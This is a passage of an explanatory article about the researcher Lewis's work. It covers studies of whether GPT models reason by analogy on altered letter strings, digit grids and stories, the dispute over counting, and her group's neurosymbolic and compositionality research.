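The researchers recruited 263 people online and gave each of them 14 puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets.

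| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well whatever the alphabet. The models did worse with reordered alphabets and worst with symbols. This is the paper's clearest evidence against the 2023 claim, but it doesn't independently confirm the conference paper, because the two papers appear to use the same data. Both report 1,876 human answers and identical model scores for these puzzles.

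The results on the harder puzzles are less clear. People got only about a third of them right, and their accuracy also fell sharply when a puzzle combined symbols with one generalisation. People and models all did poorly on puzzles with three generalisations, whether or not the alphabet was familiar, so these puzzles reveal little about robustness. GPT-3 appears to do almost as well as people on puzzles with one generalisation, but the difficult symbol puzzles lowered the human average, and GPT-3 never took those because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

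Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the altered alphabets by asking for the letter just after or before a given one. Where the reordering affected the pair, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3 scored 82% for the next letter. GPT-3.5 scored 95% for the next letter and 75% for the previous one. Misreading the alphabet may therefore explain some of GPT-3.5's failures, but it doesn't explain GPT-4's.

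A difference in instructions complicates the comparison with people. Human participants saw one simple solved example, while the models' prompt had none. Lewis and Mitchell also tried a prompt modelled on the human instructions, with a solved example, but the models did better without it. On the simplest puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's participants outscored the UCLA students, as did the students in Hodel and West's study, so GPT-3's original advantage over people depended partly on which people were tested.

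### Digit grids and stories

The digit matrices are three-by-three grids with one cell missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. Webb and colleagues had always put the blank in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions, and in a separate test replaced the digits with symbols. They tested 301 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with these percentages of correct answers:

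| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Both models outperformed people on the original grids but did much worse than them when the blank moved. GPT-4 could correctly identify the blank in each of the nine positions in a test grid, so it could parse the format. The models may have done worse because they write from left to right and can just continue the pattern when the blank is in the last cell, but Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation.

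Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference to how well people or models did. That result supports Webb and colleagues, who had designed the grids from scratch and argued that GPT-3 could not have memorised them. The symbol grids were also less demanding than the symbol alphabets, because nobody had to learn a new sequence. The symbols had no order, so the symbol version left out puzzles in which digits increase or decrease.

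The story test used 18 problems that Dedre Gentner and colleagues published in 1993. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but cannot reach them and is disappointed. The solver must choose which of two stories about Cindy, a girl in a record shop, is more analogous. In the correct one, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to check, but cannot afford them and is disappointed. In the other, Cindy wants the records, cannot afford them and then decides they are probably boring. The two stories contain similar events, but only the correct one has the same causes as the mule story.

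GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. The 240 people whose answers counted scored 78% in either order. Lewis and Mitchell then rewrote the correct stories so that they no longer matched the original sentence by sentence. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%, but Lewis and Mitchell note that 18 stories are too few to establish a difference between the two drops. GPT-4 still did slightly better than people on the rewritten stories, so the effect of order is stronger evidence than the drop in scores.

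### The dispute about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to the conference paper with a different explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions in a list. Language models are bad at counting, so they might fail for that reason even if they can reason by analogy. They published an expanded version under the same title in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

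To test this, they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. They used one of Hodel and West's shuffled alphabets, which begins "xylkwbfztn". Half the puzzles used steps of one letter and half used steps of two. Two groups of 99 and 97 people solved six puzzles each. Without code, GPT-4 answered 21.7% correctly. With code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. It usually wrote a short program that found each letter's position, although the prompt did not suggest this. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, its score fell back to 22.5%.

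Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code also helped, but it still scored well below people. In a separate test, it correctly identified the distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, although the distance was never more than two. Webb and colleagues took this as further evidence that counting was the obstacle. They also found that 38% of the errors GPT-4 made with code followed another valid rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had reported for people.

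The 2024 preprint gives enough detail to work out the scores by puzzle type. Each cell shows how many of ten puzzles GPT-4 answered correctly with code.

| Type of change | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Correct a wrong letter | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 solved 70 of the 120 puzzles. Code helped most where the rule becomes obvious once letters are turned into numbers. GPT-4 solved 1 of the 10 puzzles that involved extending a sequence, and it had not used code to measure the step in the nine it got wrong, which supports the counting explanation. Correcting and sorting remained difficult even with code, though many of the wrong answers followed another valid rule. Webb and colleagues say that GPT-4's pattern of results across puzzle types matched people's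 reasonably well.

Lewis and Mitchell replied to the preprint with their own in November 2024, arguing that the puzzles don't require counting. Suppose "bfzt" changes to "bfzn" in the alphabet above, and the solver has to change "pdic" in the same way. GPT-4 with code converts the first pair to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 6, 7, 8, 10, then looks for a number sequence that changes in the same way. A person only has to notice that *n* comes right after *t*, then replace *c* with the letter right after it to get "pdis", without knowing that *c* is the 24th letter. Lewis and Mitchell add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string puzzles so that arithmetic would play no part.

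Lewis and Mitchell are right that steps of one letter don't require counting, and GPT-4 had shown that it could find the next letter in an altered alphabet. However, solving the puzzle also requires recognising how the letters in the first pair are related. The 10.8% score suggests that GPT-4 often failed to do this, whether or not "counting" is the best name for the problem. Steps of two letters come closer to requiring real counting.

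The deeper disagreement is about the conversion to numbers. Lewis and Mitchell had altered the alphabet to remove familiar material, and the code restores some of it by turning the puzzle into a familiar number sequence. Webb and colleagues accept this description but consider the conversion partly humanlike, since people often solve a strange problem by relating it to one they know. They also argue that researchers should separate analogical reasoning from the other skills a test requires, as they would when testing young children. The principle is fair, but the reply covers only letter strings. Poor counting does not obviously explain why GPT-4 did worse when the blank moved or when the correct story came second.

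### Newer models

The models in the 2025 paper date from 2022 and 2023. Lewis and Mitchell tried two later versions of GPT-4 on the grids and stories, and neither did better than the older one. They left for future work both step-by-step prompting and models trained to reason before answering, because their aim was to check published claims about simple zero-shot prompts. They also agreed with Webb and colleagues that such prompts are the most appropriate test of analogical reasoning.

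Later studies of similar puzzles have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave letter-string puzzles to children, adults and language models, first in the Latin alphabet, then in Greek letters and then in symbols. Mitchell was a co-author, and Claire Stevenson now also works with Lewis. Children and adults easily applied the same method to the unfamiliar characters, while the models did not. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2024, so its results may not hold for the newest models.

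Other models have done better. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 3 matched people on a related task involving word meanings, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) repeated the original digit-grid test with Mixtral, an open model, and confirmed Webb and colleagues' results. But it used the original grids, so the objection about moved blanks still applies.

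Models that reason before answering also do well on ordinary analogy questions. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), they scored between 83% and 91% on the analogy part of a logic test. High scores can have more than one cause, though. Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* that eight models did at least as well as children on verbal analogies but relied heavily on associations between words.

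If Webb and colleagues are right about counting, reasoning models should have overcome much of the difficulty. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Counting letters is close to the skill that Webb and colleagues thought GPT-4 lacked, though it is not the same as following a new alphabet.

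Researchers have also looked inside the models for signs of abstract rules. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which Webb co-wrote, identified three stages. Some parts of the network turn the input into abstract variables, others continue the pattern among those variables, and others turn the result back into a specific word or letter. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applied a similar analysis to letter strings in two small open models. After two solved examples, both could usually replace the last letter with its successor. Replacing the first letter with its predecessor was harder, and one model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time.

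None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026 on Lewis and Mitchell's reordered alphabets or moved blanks. Current models can reason step by step and run code, the two aids that raised GPT-4's scores, so they will probably do much better on the simple letter strings than GPT-4 did with a plain prompt. Lewis and Mitchell designed their zero-shot test to find out whether models can still do well without those aids, as most people can.

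## Back in Amsterdam: joining symbols and neural networks (2024–2026)

Lewis returned to the ILLC in 2024, before the full analogy study appeared in 2025. She came on a MacGillavry Fellowship, part of a programme that the University of Amsterdam created in 2010 to bring more women onto the permanent staff of its science faculty. The fellowship also allowed her to start a research group, CALM (Compositionality and Abstraction in Language and other Modalities). The group wants to find out what the leading AI models can and cannot do, and to build smaller neurosymbolic systems that are easier to interpret.

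In December 2025 Lewis won a joint fellowship at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS) with the linguist Lucia Donatelli and the psychologist Claire Stevenson. It runs through the academic year 2026/27. According to NIAS's *Abstraction, Broad Generalization, and Composition*, the three are asking how analogical reasoning emerges in people and whether machines can replicate it. Donatelli, who coordinates the group, studies how people recombine familiar concepts. Stevenson traces how children move from associating things to reasoning about relations. Lewis is asking what representations an AI model needs to reason by analogy.

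### Turning symbols into vectors

Symbolic theories of analogy, such as Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983), describe a situation as objects and the relations between them. An analogy pairs the objects in one situation with the objects in another so that the relations match. If a dog bites a man and a cat scratches a vet, the analogy pairs the dog with the cat because each is the attacker. A neural network works only with lists of numbers, so it needs some way to record who is the attacker.

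Lewis's NIAS project page describes a plan to implement such theories in neural networks by three methods. One is the grammar-based model from Oxford. Another is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It represents a structure as a set of fillers, such as "dog" and "man", each bound to a role, such as subject or object.

Suppose dog = (2, 1) and man = (0, 3), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Binding multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a small table. The table for a sentence is the sum of the tables for its parts. The example leaves out the verb, which would have its own role, because it is the same in both sentences below.

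| | Subject bound to its role | Object bound to its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 3) | (2, 0), (1, 3) |
| Man bites dog | (0, 0), (3, 0) | (0, 2), (0, 1) | (0, 2), (3, 1) |

Each cell lists the two rows of a table. Adding the plain word vectors would give (2, 4) for both sentences, but here the sums differ. A network can also recover who did the biting by multiplying each row by the subject vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results. This gives (2, 1), the vector for "dog", for the first sentence and (0, 3), the vector for "man", for the second.

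The role vectors don't have to be this simple. With subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), "dog bites man" becomes (2, 2), (4, −2), where neither word's vector appears. Multiplying by the subject vector and halving the result still gives (2, 1), the vector for "dog". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that words can be recovered exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a combination of the others.

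These representations are also compact. With 300 numbers per word and three roles, a sentence takes 900 numbers, far fewer than a single verb needs in the Oxford model. But the Oxford model uses the verb to calculate the sentence's meaning, while a tensor product only stores the sentence's structure, so the network still has to learn what follows from one thing biting another.

The third method, Logic Tensor Networks, adds logical rules that a network can learn from. Samy Badreddine, Artur d'Avila Garcez and colleagues set it out in 2022. It represents things as vectors, and neural networks estimate how far a term such as "dog" or "animal" applies to each of them, from 0 to 1. A rule such as "every dog is an animal" then gets a score, and training adjusts the networks to raise that score. One standard formula scores "if *a* then *b*" as 1 − *a* + *ab*. Something that counts as a dog to degree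 0.9 but as an animal only to degree 0.6 gives the rule a score of 0.64. The choice of formula matters, because the method borrows these degrees of truth from fuzzy logic, whose minimum rule failed on the goldfish.

Lewis expects neurosymbolic models to be less easily misled by surface similarities than ordinary networks, while still learning from data. The CLIP study gives reason for caution, because its grammar-based model had built-in structure and still failed on new combinations.

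### When adding is enough

In 2025 the group published two studies of how existing networks combine concepts. In the first, *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) examined how far a model's embedding of a sentence, the vector that represents it, is the sum of its parts. They used 2,458 sentences from conversations with virtual assistants, each labelled with three or four concepts from a list of 47. For instance, a request for an adventure film at a cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre".

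The sentences contain 90 combinations of concepts. The researchers averaged the embeddings for each combination and then held out one combination at a time. They solved *AX* = *U* as closely as possible, where *A* records which concepts each remaining combination contains and *U* holds the embeddings of those combinations. The solution *X* gives a vector for each concept. They then predicted the embedding of the held-out combination by adding the vectors for its concepts. For comparison, they repeated the procedure 100 times with shuffled labels.

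| Model | Cosine similarity to true embedding | With shuffled labels | Correct combination among five nearest | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The sums predict new combinations far better than chance. They also predict words from their parts, though less well. With the older Word2Vec vectors, predictions made from roots and suffixes, as in weight + y + ly = weightily, had an average similarity of 0.44 to the actual word vectors.

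However, the labels record only which concepts a sentence mentions, so the test doesn't require a model to track who does what to whom, which is where addition fails.

The paper's claim that compositionality rises steadily during training is also doubtful. In a version of BERT, the similarity between predicted and true embeddings rose from 0.88 after 20,000 training steps to 0.95 after 2 million. But the score with shuffled labels rose too, and the real score's lead over it shrank from 14% to 5%. The correct combination was among the five nearest matches 44% of the time before any training and 48% at the end. Some of this success is probably because sentences about the same things share words.

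A similar problem affects the finding that compositionality falls in SBERT's last layer. The similarity drops there from 0.94 to 0.78, but its margin over shuffled labels grows from 0.11 to 0.29.

### When the arrangement matters

The second study, *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, tested concept binding, the harder case. Pearson and colleagues added a fourth shape, the cone, to the CLIP test and again kept some combinations out of training.

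They trained CLIP, ViLT and the Diffusion Classifier, which adds noise to a picture and checks which caption best helps its image generator predict that noise. For pictures of two objects, the easy version of the test had three captions to choose from, all describing new combinations. The hard version had five, including familiar combinations and two captions that mixed up the objects in the picture. The relations were "left" and "right". The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new combinations after training.

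| Model | One object | Two objects, easy | Two objects, hard | Relations, easy | Relations, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.2 | 80.2 | 23.4 | 94.1 | 34.8 |
| ViLT | 77.2 | 99.3 | 83.5 | 65.0 | 25.5 |
| Diffusion Classifier | 99.5 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 87.2 | 38.3 |

(The paper's row for ViLT on hard relations partly repeats the scores from before training, so 25.5 may be a misprint.)

Guessing would score 20% on the hard versions. CLIP scored 75.4% on the hard two-object test with combinations it had seen in training, so it had learned those combinations without learning to recombine their parts. The Diffusion Classifier scored only 51.9% on familiar pairs of objects, lower than on new ones, which suggests it did not bind colours to shapes consistently either.

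The cause of the relational failures is visible in two of the models. CLIP's closest neighbours to the caption "cube left sphere" included "sphere left cube" and "cube right sphere", which both describe the opposite arrangement. When asked for a cylinder to the right of a cone, the image generator drew the cylinder on the left, as in its training pictures.

The study also casts some doubt on the earlier CLIP results. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues had trained CLIP on wrong captions as well as right ones, and some of the wrong captions were correct answers in the later test. Pearson and colleagues used only correct captions, and CLIP did better on new combinations. They suspect that the older method had taught CLIP to reject those answers.

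### What a model does and how it does it

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Lewis co-wrote, bases its argument on the point that test scores alone cannot show how a model represents what it sees or reads. Systematicity means that anyone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that it requires structured representations in the mind. Researchers often cite that argument when testing neural networks, but most of their tests measure only behaviour.

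Animal research shows how a test can mislead. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a mixed one. Experiments showed that some animals were responding to how varied the items were, although their success had looked like an understanding of "same" and "different".

A network can likewise pass a badly designed test by using a shortcut. If a test requires systematicity and the network passes, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has structured representations, but only examining the network's internal activity can confirm this. A network that fails may still have the right representations but not use them. The survey describes a network whose internal activity contained the variables needed for a task, but which failed on new cases. It succeeded once researchers added a second network that took those variables as input.

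The survey also grades tests by how much they demand, on a scale that the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity means handling new combinations of words that all appeared in the same grammatical positions in training, while strong systematicity means handling words in positions they never occupied in training. By this standard, Lewis's own CLIP test measures only the weak kind. Claims about the strong kind may have to be limited to specially trained models, because outsiders do not know what large commercial models were trained on.

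A later study from the group shows why it helps to look inside a model. Pearson, Wray and Lewis (2026), in *Probing Negation Understanding in Vision-Language Models With Object Attention*, found that one model shifted its attention to the alternative object when a statement contained a negation. They then disabled individual attention heads, the parts of the network that direct attention, and the results suggested that the shift was only a by-product rather than the model's way of processing "not".

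### Lewis's public views and the 2026 evidence

In a January 2026 profile by the University of Amsterdam, Lewis says that current models perform well because they have trained on so much data, but do worse on data unlike any they have seen. The profile gives the example that changing the people's names in a simple sum about apples can lower the scores of GPT models. The NIAS project page makes the stronger claim that the evidence suggests language models "rely largely on shallow pattern matching", whereas people can reason with symbols.

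AI's mathematical results in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. In October, for example, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Nobody had written a proof that the models could have copied. They may have recombined known techniques to find one, but doing so on that scale is not shallow.

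The best reply on Lewis's side is that a proof has to succeed only once, and a checker can reject any number of failed attempts. Lewis and Mitchell instead measured how often a model still solves an easy problem after a small change. A model could be brilliant at its best and still be unreliable. Lean is also a symbolic system, so a neural network working with it is already a kind of neurosymbolic AI. In this case, though, the Lean version came a day after the proof, so the checker confirmed the discovery but does not explain how it was made.

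Owers, Simpson and Lewis (2026), in *As Easy as Rocket Science*, tested a range of language models on figurative sentences that contain negations. Combining figurative language with negation could be particularly difficult for the models, and the results depended heavily on the style of the prompt. This newer evidence supports the claim that models can be fragile, but not that they mostly match surface patterns.

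The most direct challenge to Lewis's contrast between symbols and networks comes from McCoy and colleagues, who looked for tensor products inside networks that nobody had designed to use them. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a trained network and record the vectors it produces for a set of inputs.
2. Fit an equation with the form of a tensor product, learning vectors for the fillers and roles, so that its output comes as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
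3. Put the equation's output into the network in place of the original vectors and see whether the network still gives the same answers.

The answers changed little, if at all. The researchers found such structure in seven language models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and studied one of them, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This partly answers a standard objection in the 2025 survey, that finding information inside a network does not prove the network uses it.

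The equation also worked for words in roles it had not been fitted on, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This suggests that the network binds all words to roles in a similar way. The result is not evidence of Hadley's strong systematicity, because the language model's training data surely included sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

These results weaken the case for building symbols into networks to improve their performance, since ordinary training can apparently produce similar structure. Lewis can reply that a network may have such structure for familiar tasks and still use shortcuts elsewhere, as several examples in the survey show. The results also suggest that tensor products are a sensible choice for the NIAS project, because they already describe much of what successful networks do.

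Lewis also wants to join symbols and networks to help explain how models work. "Theoretically, we don't know how they arrive at their answers," Lewis says of current models in the university profile. An abstract for a 2025 talk, in the University of Edinburgh's *Friday 31 January 2025, 11am* (2024), adds that proprietary models are especially opaque and that compositional methods could help to analyse what large networks represent. McCoy and colleagues' equation is one such analysis, although it covers only particular tasks. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) located parts of language models' internal representations that affect how the models handle metaphor, and used them to control how metaphorical the output was.

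### Work related to AI safety

None of Lewis's papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing, is about AI alignment or regulation. The closest she comes to a safety argument is in the ethics section of the 2025 survey, where Vegner and colleagues say that thoroughly testing claims of systematicity, and checking them against a model's representations, should encourage more reliable and predictable models.

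In March 2026 CALM announced that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had accepted a workshop on compositional learning, subtitled "Safety, Interpretability, and Agents". The announcement uses "we" when mentioning the speakers and invites submissions, which suggests that someone in the group helped to organise the workshop. But the ICML programme lists only Giacomo Camposampiero and Pietro Barbiero, so Lewis's own role is unclear. The abstract of ICML's *2nd Workshop on Compositional Learning*, held on 11 July, is mainly about robustness and generalisation. One invited talk, Aya Ismail's *Interpretability by Design: Why We Should Build Models We Can Understand* (2026), had a subtitle close to Lewis's own position.
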